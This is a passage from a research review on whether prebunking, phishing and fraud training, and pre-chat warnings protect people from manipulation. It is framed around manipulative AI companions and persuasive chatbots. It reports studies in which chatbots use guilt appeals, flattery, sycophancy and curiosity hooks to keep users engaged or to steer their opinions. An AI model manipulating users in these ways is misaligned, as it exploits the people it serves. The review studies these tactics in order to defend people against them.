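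The most optimistic estimate comes from a field study on Instagram, which had no immediate test. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) showed British users aged 18 to 34 a 19-second advertisement about emotional manipulation. One to ten days later, they used a poll to ask users to identify the manipulation in a made-up headline. About 60% of the treated users who responded answered correctly, compared with 38% of the control group. Five months later the figures were 66% and 44%, so the gap was still about 22 percentage points.

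Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge several limitations that cast doubt on whether the advertisement worked for five months. The poll had only one headline and two possible answers, so it could not separate discernment from response bias. Only about 1% of users responded. The treated group included only people who had watched at least half of the advertisement, and Instagram's system did not allow full randomization. It would also be surprising if the effect of a 19-second video did not fade in five months when the effects of longer treatments fade so much in days. Differences between the two groups of users seem at least as likely to explain the result.

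### Remembering the lesson or feeling threatened

If inoculation works through threat, as McGuire thought, protection might fade because the sense of threat fades. Or people might forget what they learned.

Based on the 2025 experiments, Maertens and colleagues combined these ideas in what they call the memory-motivation model. In this model, inoculation makes people feel vulnerable to manipulation, which motivates them to engage with the lesson, and engaging with it helps them remember it. How long they stay protected depends mainly on how well they remember the lesson.

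The researchers tested the model by asking participants 12 factual questions about the treatment, such as which example the video had used, and asking how motivated they felt to resist misinformation. Memory was consistently the strongest predictor of protection. In the game experiment, motivation did not directly predict how people rated misinformation, but it did predict how much they remembered.

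These correlations may not be causal, because careful people may both remember more of a video and be better at spotting manipulation. The final video experiment provides a stronger test, because it randomly assigned people to different boosters about nine days after the first video. The threat booster used emotional music and warned about manipulative content, but did not explain how the manipulation works. The memory booster repeated the explanation without the music or the warnings. Other people rewatched the original video or saw an unrelated one.

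| Second video | Effect on discernment after 29 days (standard deviations) | Extra correct answers on the 12-question memory test |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated video | 0.23 | – |
| Threat booster | 0.26 | 0.20 (could be chance) |
| Original video again | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Memory booster | 0.44 | 0.54 |

The memory booster worked much better than the others, and the threat booster added almost nothing. This supports the view that remembering the lesson matters more than feeling threatened, but there are two complications.

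The threat booster raised motivation by only 0.03 points on a seven-point scale, so we can't tell from the experiment what a real increase in motivation would have done. Maertens and colleagues accept that a warning with no content to process may have had little chance of working.

The other complication, which is harder to fit into the model, is that watching the original video again improved memory at least as much as the memory booster did but barely improved discernment. Perhaps people got better at answering questions about the video but not at using what it taught. Similarly, the game experiment's five-minute booster clearly improved memory but had no clear effect on how people rated misinformation. Repeating the climate text looked more useful, though the difference between one reading and two could be due to chance.

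A booster should therefore explain the tactic again. For users of AI companions, it might show them a new guilt appeal and let them practice answering it. A reminder that companion apps can be manipulative would be more like the threat booster, which had little effect.

A longer first lesson does not seem to be a good substitute for boosters. In one of the 2025 experiments, a 30-second video worked as well as a version lasting 1 minute 48 seconds. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) describes an hour of in-person media-literacy training in India that produced no measurable improvement in people's ability to identify misinformation.

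### Where older research disagrees

Early inoculation researchers, including McGuire, often expected resistance to grow for a while before it faded. The 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains instead found that resistance was about equally strong immediately after inoculation and after a moderate delay, then declined after two weeks.

The 2025 experiments suggest that the effect of inoculation starts to decay sooner and decays fastest at first, as in a forgetting curve. Maertens and colleagues disagree with one of their earlier studies, which found no significant decay in the effect of the climate message after a week.

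This may be partly because some people learned to defend a belief and others learned to recognize a trick. People can keep thinking of reasons for a belief, but they may have little cause to think about a trick again until they meet it. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the climate text defended a belief and still lost half its effect in eight days.

Older and newer studies agree more on threat and boosters. The meta-analysis found no significant increase in resistance when people felt more threatened, which fits the later emphasis on memory. An older experiment with 230 people compared delays of two, four and six weeks. Resistance weakened over time, but a second inoculation message showed some potential to prolong it. Resistance also survived three attacks, which is encouraging for people who expect to meet the same tactic repeatedly.

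Researchers know much less about when to give boosters. Participants in the 2025 experiments and the *Bad Vaxx* study all received them around day 10, so these studies cannot show whether another schedule would work better. *Countering the Forgetting of Novel Health Information with 'Social Boosting'* (2025) reports that boosters have kept effects going for at least 44 days, but that providing them regularly would take substantial resources. Van der Linden and colleagues are more optimistic in their American Psychological Association statement, which reports that effects last a week or more after a single treatment and three months or more with brief reminders.

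### An illustration: what a two-week half-life would mean

As a hypothetical example, suppose training improves people's resistance by 0.40 standard deviations and this effect halves every two weeks. Without boosters, the effect remaining after *t* weeks is 0.40 × 0.5^(*t*/2). Suppose also that a booster every four weeks restores the full effect, which then fades at the same rate.

| Weeks after training | Effect without boosters | Effect with a booster every four weeks |
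|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 just before the booster, 0.40 just after |
| 8 | 0.025 | 0.10 just before the booster, 0.40 just after |

At an effect size of 0.40, a trained person would resist better than an untrained one about 61 times in 100. At 0.10, this drops to about 53 times in 100, and at 0.025 it is barely better than chance.

Monthly boosters help, but people still have little protection towards the end of each month. Over the eight weeks, the average effect is 0.22 with monthly boosters and 0.14 with none. A booster every two weeks would raise the average to 0.29 and keep the effect from falling below 0.20.

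The two-week half-life is not an estimate, and the experiments imply very different rates of decay. The first eight days of the climate experiment imply a half-life of about eight days, but by day 29 people had about four times as much protection left as that rate predicts. The final video experiment implies a half-life of nearly 12 weeks, though an immediate test helped preserve the effect. In Capewell's video experiment, people who took no immediate test lost essentially all of the effect within two days. Maertens and colleagues suggest that forgetting may slow after enough boosters. If so, designers could gradually space the boosters further apart.

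### Months with a companion

The young adults whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed had spent weeks or months with their AI companions. If the effect of training halved every two weeks and users were trained when they signed up, almost none of it would remain after six months. The effect would also be strongest when it is least useful, at the start, when users probably find it easiest to leave. It may wear off long before they feel responsible for the companion's happiness.

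Boosters could help when the effect of inoculation fades, but someone has to provide them. An employer can make staff repeat their phishing training, but a person who uses an AI companion at home has no one to require it. The app could provide boosters, but the company behind it has little reason to keep reminding users how to leave.

The effects of persuasion also fade, but lasting protection may still matter because an AI companion can try again every evening. In experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a single conversation with an AI initially moved people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points. Five to ten months later, the effect was 1.9 points. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that the effects of manipulative chatbot messages were still present a week later, and that people recovered less after repeated exposure.

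Repeated manipulation could also unintentionally reinforce the training. A user who recognizes a guilt appeal and closes the app anyway has practiced what they learned, much as participants in the three-month *Bad News* experiment did each time they rated headlines. This works only if the user can recognize the tactic in wording that the training didn't include.

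## Does training against one technique carry over to others, and to behaviour?

Experiments have found that training against one manipulation technique carries over somewhat to recognizing others, but much less to judging truth or changing behaviour. An AI companion may reword a guilt appeal such as "You're leaving already?" or switch to flattery, so for training to help, users have to apply it to techniques they did not practise on. They also have to use it to judge whether a message is true or its advice is good, and remember it in ordinary use, when no researcher asks them whether a message is manipulative.

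### From one technique to another

Cross-protection is resistance to an attack that the training did not cover. In McGuire's experiment, the untrained attacks were new objections to the same belief, and refutations alone gave almost no protection against them. Later researchers looked for protection across topics. Kimberly Parker, Bobi Ivanov and Josh Compton reported in 2012 that a message defending students' attitudes towards condom use also gave some protection to their opposition to binge drinking, a related issue. Roozenbeek and colleagues cite an experiment by Lewandowsky and Yesilada in which inoculation videos made people more resistant to both Islamist and Islamophobic content.

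A chatbot's user needs protection against different techniques as well as on different topics. *Tune in to the prebunking network!* (Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) tested six videos on different techniques, each lasting 60 to 90 seconds. Three, tested on 1,583 people in Britain, covered polarization (setting one group against another), conspiracy theories and fake experts. The other three, tested on 1,603 people in the United States, covered bad arguments: whataboutism (answering an accusation by pointing to someone else's wrongdoing), moving the goalposts (demanding new evidence once someone has met the first demand) and the straw man (attacking a distorted version of what an opponent said).

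Each person watched one of these videos or an unrelated one about freezer burn, then rated how manipulative 12 social media posts were. The posts covered all three techniques in that experiment, and each came in a manipulative or a neutral version. The table shows how much better people were at telling the two versions apart than the freezer burn group was.

| Video | Effect on its own technique (standard deviations) | Untrained techniques with a clear effect |
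|---|---|---|
| Polarization | 0.20 | Fake experts (0.22) |
| Conspiracy theories | 0.17 (could be chance) | None |
| Fake experts | 0.02 (could be chance) | None |
| Whataboutism | 0.16 (could be chance) | Moving the goalposts (0.25) |
| Moving the goalposts | 0.04 (could be chance) | Whataboutism (0.19) |
| Straw man | 0.23 | Whataboutism (0.37), moving the goalposts (0.23) |

This is evidence of cross-protection, but the pattern is odd because a lesson that carries over to other techniques should normally help most with the one it teaches. Only two of the six videos clearly improved discernment for the technique they taught, while five of the 12 possible effects on untrained techniques were clear. The whataboutism video had a clearer effect on discernment for moving the goalposts than for whataboutism.

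The videos may have made people more alert to bad arguments in general, with the improvement showing up wherever the manipulative and neutral posts were easiest to tell apart. In the American experiment, people also rated the posts about their own video's technique first, so they may have had some practice by the time they reached the rest. The moving-the-goalposts video barely changed people's discernment because it made them more suspicious of both the manipulative and the neutral posts about its technique.

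Participants rated the posts straight after the video, so the experiments can't show whether cross-protection lasts. The six techniques are also all ways of misleading people in public debate. Carry-over may be harder to achieve between guilt trips and compliments, which have less in common than straw man arguments and whataboutism.

### From spotting emotion to judging truth

A person can learn to notice emotional manipulation and still believe false claims. Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) tested this in five experiments with 7,286 people, reported in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*. Most earlier tests had used invented posts that made no clearly true or false claim. These experiments used headlines based on real news, some true and some false, and varied whether the wording was emotionally manipulative.

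An inoculation video about emotional manipulation made people better at identifying it, but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. They improved at that only when the researchers paired the video with an accuracy prompt, which draws attention to whether content is accurate. The combination worked by increasing belief in true headlines. In an interview, *Gordon Pennycook on how to improve a prebunking technique*, Pennycook explains the prompt by saying that people care about the truth, but when they decide what to share, they are often thinking about whether a post is important or will make them look good.

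In one of these experiments, spotting emotion was not enough because half of the true headlines and half of the false ones used emotional language. Each person rated 16 true and 16 false headlines. Someone who rejected every emotional headline and accepted every neutral one would have been right about eight false headlines and eight true ones, which is no better than guessing.

Outside the laboratory, emotional language is a slightly better clue, because deceptive posts use it more often than other posts do. But most of what people read is true, so most emotional posts are probably true too. Suppose that 5% of posts are false, and that 60% of false posts and 30% of true ones use emotional language. Out of 1,000 posts, 30 false ones and 285 true ones would be emotional, so fewer than one emotional post in ten would be false.

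People also seem to distrust emotional language without training. Phillips, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims*, reanalysed ratings from the 509 people in the control group of the experiment with 32 headlines. On a six-point scale, emotional wording lowered belief in false headlines by 0.35 points and in true ones by 0.14. In two new experiments with about 1,000 people each, people also believed the emotional version of a false claim less than the plain version. A video that teaches people to be wary of emotional language may therefore be teaching them something they already do.

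It is less clear that people were reacting to the emotion itself. In one of the new experiments, emotional wording reduced belief much less in cases where it clearly upset readers more than plain wording did. The paper's results section reports this pattern, but its discussion section describes the opposite. If the results section is right, readers may have distrusted the lurid style more than the appeal to their feelings. Distrust of a lurid style would be little help against a chatbot that makes its appeals in a gentle, friendly tone.

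Emotional language can also affect what people do without making them believe anything. Phillips and colleagues examined about 34,000 posts on X that other users had annotated with corrections or context. Posts with very negative language got about a third more retweets than posts with hardly any, after adjusting for factors such as the author's follower count. This is only a correlation, but it resembles the result of the Jessie experiment, where a curiosity hook kept people chatting even though readers found it manipulative.

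Van der Linden and colleagues accept that a message can be emotional without being misleading. They reply that the same content can be presented without exploiting people's emotions, and that inoculation makes people aware of attempts to manipulate their feelings, so they can take this into account when judging whether a message is true. This is a reasonable defence of teaching people to recognize manipulation, but it also means that a good recognition score is not evidence that people will believe fewer falsehoods.

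### From a survey to a social media feed

Roozenbeek and colleagues tested the emotional-language video from their 2022 study in two laboratory experiments with about 1,070 people each. Participants saw posts one at a time and answered whether each was manipulative and whether they would share it. The video improved both recognition of manipulation and willingness to share, but the effect on willingness to share was about half as large.

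They then ran two of their videos as advertisements on YouTube, one about emotional language and one about false dichotomies (pretending that there are only two options). About 967,000 American users watched at least 30 seconds of one of them. Within a day, YouTube showed a random 30% of these users a headline and asked which technique, if any, it contained. The researchers compared 11,432 answers from this group with 11,200 from similar users who had not seen either video.

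The overall effect was a Cohen's h of 0.09, just short of the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect that they would consider meaningful. Cohen's h measures the gap between two percentages. The effect was 0.13 for false dichotomies and 0.05 for emotional language. An h of 0.05 corresponds to a gain of at most 2.5 percentage points, and 0.09 to at most 4.5. Van der Linden and colleagues later describe the average gain on YouTube as 5% to 10%, which is too high if they mean percentage points.

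Every test headline used one of the two techniques, so the question could not separate discernment from response bias. The emotional-language video warned about negative emotions such as anger and fear. It slightly improved recognition for a headline about terrible hospital care and one about a "horrific" TV show, but had no detectable effect for one about an airline's "SO heartwarming" treatment of its passengers. This last result comes from only one headline, but it suggests that learning to be wary of outrage may not make people wary of warmth like a flattering chatbot's.

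YouTube does not release data on users' behaviour, so the experiment could not test whether the video changed what people watched or shared. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) studied behaviour in a simulated feed in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*. Across four experiments, 3,832 people scrolled through 54 to 120 posts. The researchers told them to browse, like and share as they usually would, and did not ask them whether any post was manipulative. Partway through, participants had to watch either the emotional-language video or a video about bananas, freezer burn or curling.

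| Where people met the posts | What the researchers measured | Effect of the emotional-language video |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, one post at a time | Recognition of emotional manipulation | d = 0.49 and 0.67 |
| Laboratory, one post at a time | Stated willingness to share | d = 0.21 and 0.34 |
| YouTube, one question within a day | Recognition of emotional language | h = 0.05 |
| Simulated feed, with emotional manipulation and neutral posts | Sharing | d = 0.16 |
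| Simulated feed, with four other manipulation techniques added | Sharing | No clear effect |
| Simulated feed of real tweets | Sharing | No clear effect |

The video reduced sharing only in the feed where all the manipulative posts used emotional language. When the feed also included personal attacks, scapegoating and other techniques, people shared the emotionally manipulative posts as much as the control group did. The video had no reliable effect on likes in any of the experiments, and the results for how long people looked at each post were inconclusive. There was weak evidence that the video affected engagement with posts using the other techniques.

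Wang and colleagues conclude that people struggle to apply the lesson on their own when other content competes for their attention. They also suggest that a feed full of clear examples may have helped people consolidate what they had learned, much as an immediate test does. If so, the one positive result partly reflects practice that ordinary users would not get.

The results for real tweets are weaker evidence against inoculation than they look. The researchers picked tweets with strongly positive or negative language, and they acknowledge that these were not necessarily manipulative. Someone who had learned the lesson well would have no reason to stop sharing a sincere tweet about a holiday. The result for the mixed feed is harder to explain away, because experts wrote its emotional posts as clear examples of manipulation. The typical participant shared only one of about 50 posts in that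 feed, which makes small effects hard to detect, but the video did reduce sharing in the feed where the typical participant shared nothing.

Another simulation had a more encouraging result. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, showed real misinformation posts to 2,430 people in Britain on a simulated platform. Inoculation reduced engagement with the posts more than tags marking them as false did. However, simulations can differ in how much they prompt people to apply the lesson. Wang and colleagues argue that a single post on a static screen, unlike a scrolling feed, makes it obvious which post to apply it to.

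Van der Linden and colleagues object that people's behaviour on a simulated feed does not represent what they do on a real one. Their Instagram study was partly a response to this, but its poll also asked people directly about manipulation, so it doesn't show whether they apply the lesson when nobody asks. The study's one measure of behaviour was whether users clicked a link to learn more about prebunking. Treated users did so in 0.31% of cases, compared with 0.11% for the control group. However, the treated users had already watched at least half of an advertisement on the subject, so they may have been more interested to begin with, and clicking a link doesn't show that someone can resist manipulation.

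Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, tested whether inoculation changes what people share on Twitter, now X. They ran two advertising campaigns based on a pool of 967,640 accounts. One group was assigned a 30-second video about emotional manipulation and the other a video about how children learn. They found no meaningful change in what the accounts posted or retweeted. In the first campaign, about 0.47% of tweets with links led to unreliable websites in both groups.

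They blame this mainly on how the platform delivered the advertisements. At most about 7.5% of the accounts they targeted saw the video, and they could not tell which ones. If the video affected only people who saw it, averaging over all the targeted accounts would make the effect about 13 times smaller. An effect of 0.16, the size Wang and colleagues found in their most favourable feed, would shrink to about 0.01. The campaigns therefore provide very little evidence about what the video does to people who watch it.

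Roozenbeek and colleagues also argue that sharing is hard to change with any short lesson. Few people share misinformation, and many who do have political motives or share out of habit. The lesson can only change the behaviour of someone who would have shared a misleading post by mistake, pays attention to the video, and sees such a post before the effect wears off. They suggest that training might have benefits that measures of sharing miss, such as helping people ignore bad content. This is plausible, but Wang and colleagues measured how long people looked at manipulative posts and found no consistent change.

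### What protection against a chatbot would need

Protection against any manipulative technique a chatbot uses has to carry over from training to an actual conversation. This may be easier in some ways than in a social media feed. A chatbot's messages arrive one at a time and users generally read them, so less competes for their attention. Also, most people rarely share anything on social media, while everyone who says goodbye to a companion chatbot must then decide whether to leave. But most of a chatbot's messages may be harmless, so users have to notice the manipulative ones unprompted, which the video failed to help people do in the mixed feed.

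The need for carry-over depends on which techniques the training covers. The chatbot in Sabour's study seldom used guilt, so a course on guilt trips would be little use against one like it unless the lessons carried over to flattery. Designers could cover several techniques instead, but narrower lessons seem to last longer, so broad training would probably need more boosters.

Being better at judging what is true matters less when a companion chatbot begs a user to stay, because the user has already decided to go and doesn't need to check a fact before closing the app. It matters a great deal when a chatbot gives advice or takes the user's side. If it tells someone that they were right to shout at their sister, noticing the flattery doesn't settle whether they were right, because the flattering answer is sometimes true. Pennycook's results suggest that a lesson on flattery should come with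 something like an accuracy prompt, such as asking how the sister would describe the argument, but this is a guess based on research about headlines.

Early evidence suggests that recognising manipulation and resisting it don't always go together with chatbots either. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes used manipulative tactics, and let them flag suspicious messages as they went. Participants flagged only 4% of sycophantic messages and went along with the chatbot's steering in 77% of those cases. When the chatbot implied that it had human feelings or experiences, they flagged 14% of messages but still complied 73% of the time.

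The participants also took a test of how easily misinformation fools them. Those who did better flagged more of the chatbot's manipulative messages but were not clearly less likely to do what it wanted.

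## Does training against scams and phishing work on real targets?

Workplace training against phishing makes people slightly less likely to click on a bad link, though some field studies have found no benefit. Repeated letters to people who had already lost money to fraud seem to have helped more.

Research on scam training is relevant because scams work through urgency, fear, affection and trust, as a manipulative chatbot can, and because researchers can count what people do. A phishing email imitates a message from a trusted sender to get someone to click a link or give away a password. Employers can send staff fake phishing emails without telling them which emails are tests, and record every click.

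### Phishing tests at a hospital

In embedded training, a common method, an employer sends staff harmless phishing emails, and anyone who clicks lands on a page that explains the trick. This resembles inoculation, since the email is a weakened attack and the page provides the rebuttal. But people see the rebuttal only after they fall for the attack, and those who don't click get no lesson.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The researchers sent each employee one fake phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error message. Those in the other four groups saw either general advice or an explanation of the email they had just fallen for, presented either as a page to read or as an interactive exercise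 with questions.

Averaged over the ten emails in the trial, just under 14% of the control group clicked, compared with about 12% of the training groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The table shows how much the results varied between emails.

| Subject of the fake email | Clicked, no training | Clicked, range across the four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Password reset | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
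| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Enrolment in benefits | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. Trained staff were about 25 times as likely to click on the email about vacation policy as on the one about a login problem. Employees who avoided one email often clicked on a later one. About 10% clicked in the first month, but by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once.

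The 1.7-point gap measures the effect of the whole programme, and a lesson that people studied might do more. Many people in the training groups never clicked, so they never saw a lesson. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Ho and colleagues think this low engagement helps explain why laboratory studies of phishing training report much better results. In one of those studies, volunteers spent 15 minutes on the material.

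In the interactive groups, people who had completed an exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who had not. Among people given a page to read, each completed session was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. Neither comparison was randomized. Ho and colleagues argue that if completing the exercise only showed that someone was careful, people who finished the reading page should also have done better. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because finishing the exercise meant answering every question and probably took more care than scrolling to the end of a page.

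The hospital also required all staff to take a longer security course every year. How recently they had taken it made no clear difference. Those who had finished within the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue.

### Do other workplaces show the same?

An earlier trial by Lain and colleagues, reported in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), was less favourable to training. It covered 14,000 employees of one organization over 15 months, according to Ho and colleagues. Half of the participants were shown a training page if they clicked on a phishing email. In that group, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the group without training.

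In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain and colleagues later found a small benefit from training. But as Ho and colleagues describe the results, trained employees did no better than those who only received emails warning of consequences if they failed future tests. The benefit therefore seems to come more from forewarning than from rebuttal. People may mainly have needed a reminder that phishing exists.

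*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed records from 19,341 university employees and 17 fake phishing campaigns. Employees who clicked on one email had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9% for those who hadn't clicked. Most of this gap arose because some people are consistently more likely to click than others. After adjusting for that, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing a training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

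The increase was larger when the next email used similar persuasive cues, the opposite of what a lesson about those cues should achieve. Hydari and colleagues suspect that clicking without harm emboldens people. The increase largely disappeared after training pages that discussed emotions or mental shortcuts, or that urged people to report suspicious emails. This is mildly encouraging for teaching people about emotional manipulation, but each page was used in only one campaign, so something else about those campaigns could be responsible. And because everyone who clicked saw a training page, we can't use these records to separate the effect of the page from that of the click.

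### Teaching people about fraud

Fraud lessons look more effective than phishing training when researchers ask people what they would do. In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) gave about 2,000 American adults a three-minute video, a text with the same content, or no lesson. The lesson covered five techniques, including false urgency, claims that many others have already invested, and gifts that create a sense of obligation. People then rated from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to invest in two fraudulent offers and a legitimate one. Three months later, half of those who had received a lesson got it again in the other format.

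| Lesson | Fraudulent offers, immediately | Legitimate offer, immediately | Fraudulent offers, after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Text only | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Video only | 3.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Both, three months apart | – | – | 5.2 |

Right after the training, interest in the fraudulent offers fell sharply, by more than two points, while interest in the legitimate one fell much less. Six months later, the effect of a single lesson was no longer detectable. A reminder preserved some of the effect, as boosters did in the misinformation experiments, but only about a quarter of the original drop. People who got the reminder still found the frauds more attractive than the legitimate investments, which they rated at 4.6.

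The reminder also had almost no effect on the third of participants with the lowest financial literacy. Six months later, among the third with the lowest scores on cognitive tests, those who had only read the text were less worried about losing money on the frauds than those who had received no lesson. A written lesson may therefore not help the people who most need it, and may even make them more trusting.

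More recent experiments have tried games and simulated scammers. In *ShieldUp!*, Roy, G and Mukherjee (2025) tested a 15-minute game in a randomized trial with 3,000 people in India. The game is explicitly designed to inoculate players against scam techniques, including appeals to fear, excitement and greed. Players became better at identifying scams than people who had watched awareness videos or played an unrelated game, and Roy and colleagues report that the improvement lasted at least 21 days. However, they planned to retest only the game and video groups then, so the later result has no untrained group for comparison. Participants also judged mock-ups of scams, with no money at stake.

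In Yuan, Wang and colleagues' *ImmuniFraug* (2026), an AI playing a scammer talked to Chinese undergraduates by voice or text, put them under time pressure, used persuasion when they hesitated and afterwards explained what it had done. This is probably the closest that fraud training has come to practice against a manipulative chatbot. In an experiment with 846 students, those who faced the simulated scammer did better on a test of fraud awareness than those who read official advice. But the test was eight multiple-choice questions taken straight afterwards, and students could improve on those without getting any better at hanging up on a real scammer.

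Older adults, whom scammers often target, have had less of this training. *Ability to Detect Digital Risks* (2025) tested a course for them using simulated situations, and participants improved most clearly at identifying misinformation.

### Warning people who have already been defrauded

Two field experiments followed people who had already fallen for scams. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* reports that the earlier one, published by Scheibe and colleagues in 2014, included 895 people whom US postal inspectors had identified as fraud victims. Volunteers phoned to warn them about a particular scam or, in the control group, to ask about television. The researchers did not ask for consent beforehand, so participants had no reason to think that the scam call they later received was part of a study.

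The Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* describes an experiment in which some people were warned about a grant scam and others about a different scam. Two or four weeks later, another caller tried a mock version of the grant scam on them. The caller said they qualified for a federal grant, offered to help with the application for a fee of $279, and asked them to accept a package containing an invoice.

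Both warnings made people less likely to accept without hesitation. The warning about the same scam produced more firm refusals, while the warning about a different scam produced more "skeptical acceptance", in which people became suspicious but still said yes.

The warning about the same scam worked after two weeks but not after four, while the warning about a different scam still worked after four. This appears to conflict with the misinformation research, in which narrower lessons seemed to last longer. Three kinds of call and two delays left only about 150 people in each combination, so the pattern could be due to chance.

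The other field experiment measured actual payments. US postal inspectors can intercept envelopes addressed to known scammers, and the return addresses show who has sent money. In *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention*, Langton, Preble and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned such addresses to receive no letter, one letter, or a letter followed by more mailings over about six weeks. The letter told people that they had paid a scammer and would probably hear from others, and explained how to recognize scam mail. The final sample was 2,253 addresses, about three quarters of which also appeared in scammers' older records.

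*A fraud awareness mail campaign significantly reduces rates of revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024) reports that, over the next four months, one letter reduced the rate of further payments by 8.6% and the series of mailings reduced it by 22.4%. This is the strongest evidence that a warning can change what targets of fraud do, because the study measured actual payments. The exact percentages are less certain, because the study ended up with less than 30% of its planned sample and tracked the group that got several mailings for only about two and a half months after the last one. Even with the series of mailings, nearly four fifths of the payments that would otherwise have happened presumably still did.

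### How far a companion resembles a scam

A phishing attack has an outside attacker and one identifiable mistake, the click, so the employer knows exactly when to teach. A user who stays for 20 minutes after saying goodnight to an AI companion has made no obvious mistake, and the harm, if there is any, may build up over months. The user also chose the companion and may welcome most of its messages. The 1.7 points from a hospital's email system therefore cannot serve as an estimate of what training would do for such a user.

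Some scams are closer to this than phishing is. Langton and colleagues examined the customer records of four mail scams, two of which sold the services of supposed psychics. About 62% of the victims had paid more than once. The 9% who had paid more than 20 times averaged 59 payments each, typically of a few tens of dollars, and supplied 62% of the money. For these people, the harm built up slowly as they kept returning to the exchange.

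Romance scams are an even closer match for manipulative AI companions, because affection keeps the victim involved. No trial seems to have tested whether training stops people from sending money to a romance scammer. *It didn't feel right but I needed a job so desperately* (2026), a study of people's emotions during scams, suggests that these victims may be the hardest to help while the scam is happening. Many were in denial and did not want help, and scammers may have cut them off from other people, so the study recommends directing advice to worried friends and family. In interviews reported in *Mental States*, some victims had seen a payment warning but assumed it was a general notice that did not apply to them. Users of AI companions usually know that they are talking to a machine, so they have less to deny, but they could just as easily assume that a lesson about manipulative chatbots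 does not apply to their own.

People who use AI companions would probably show little interest in training pages too. Most of the hospital employees closed the page within seconds, even though they had just learned that they had fallen for a trick. Someone who opens an app to talk to a companion has even less reason to sit through a lesson about it.

The bait matters here too. In the Jessie experiment, the curiosity hook held people more than twice as long as the needy message. A company could test different goodbyes and keep the most effective, and the difference between a weak one and a strong one could easily exceed anything users gain from a short lesson.

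The mail experiment suggests a more hopeful approach. Its letters described something the recipients had done themselves, which is harder to dismiss than general advice. For an AI companion, the equivalent might be a weekly message showing users how often they had said goodbye and how long they had stayed afterwards. This is only a guess, and it would need someone with access to the chats who wanted users to leave when they meant to, just as the postal inspectors had the envelopes and a reason to stop the payments.

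## Does training before a conversation reduce a chatbot's influence?

In two experiments from 2026, a short warning just before a conversation with a persuasive chatbot clearly reduced the chatbot's influence on people's political opinions. Longer training has had weaker or less certain effects, but the studies of it were much smaller. Nearly all of this research tested people straight after the training, and none of it used chatbots that people had grown attached to.

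### A warning before a political conversation

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk to a chatbot that tried to change their minds. Some first read a general warning, under 60 words long, that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. The control group read no warning.

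The paper calls this an AI literacy intervention, but it is closer to forewarning. Participants did not see examples of manipulative messages, learn how to answer them, or practice doing so. The intervention is based on the idea that people resist persuasion more when they recognize that someone is trying to persuade them.

In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with xAI's Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against the person's initial position, or in a random direction if that position was near the middle of the scale. Some people in the second experiment read a specific warning, which added that the AI had instructions to persuade them to agree (or disagree) with the statement they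 were about to discuss.

Without a warning, opinions moved towards the chatbot's side by an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale. Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced this shift by 48.1%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%.

The true reduction may be smaller than that. Pooling the results in points instead of percentages gives a reduction of 2.06 points, about a quarter of the 8.4-point shift. The two calculations weight the topics differently, and the chatbot's influence varied a lot between topics. The 8.4 points are also a rough estimate, and some of that shift may not be persuasion, because people who give an extreme answer once often give a milder one the next time. This would affect warned and unwarned people alike, so it can't explain the difference between them, but it makes any percentage less exact. It seems safest to conclude that the warnings removed between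 a quarter and a half of the chatbot's effect.

The general warning worked about as well as the specific one. In the second experiment, the specific warning reduced the shift by 3.50 points and the general one by 3.23, a difference that could easily be chance. This is useful because a general warning doesn't depend on knowing a chatbot's hidden objective, which users seldom do. However, these chatbots argued openly, so people who read only the general warning could probably work out which way the chatbot was pushing them within a message or two. When a chatbot steers someone towards a product or another half hour of conversation, its aim may be much harder to detect.

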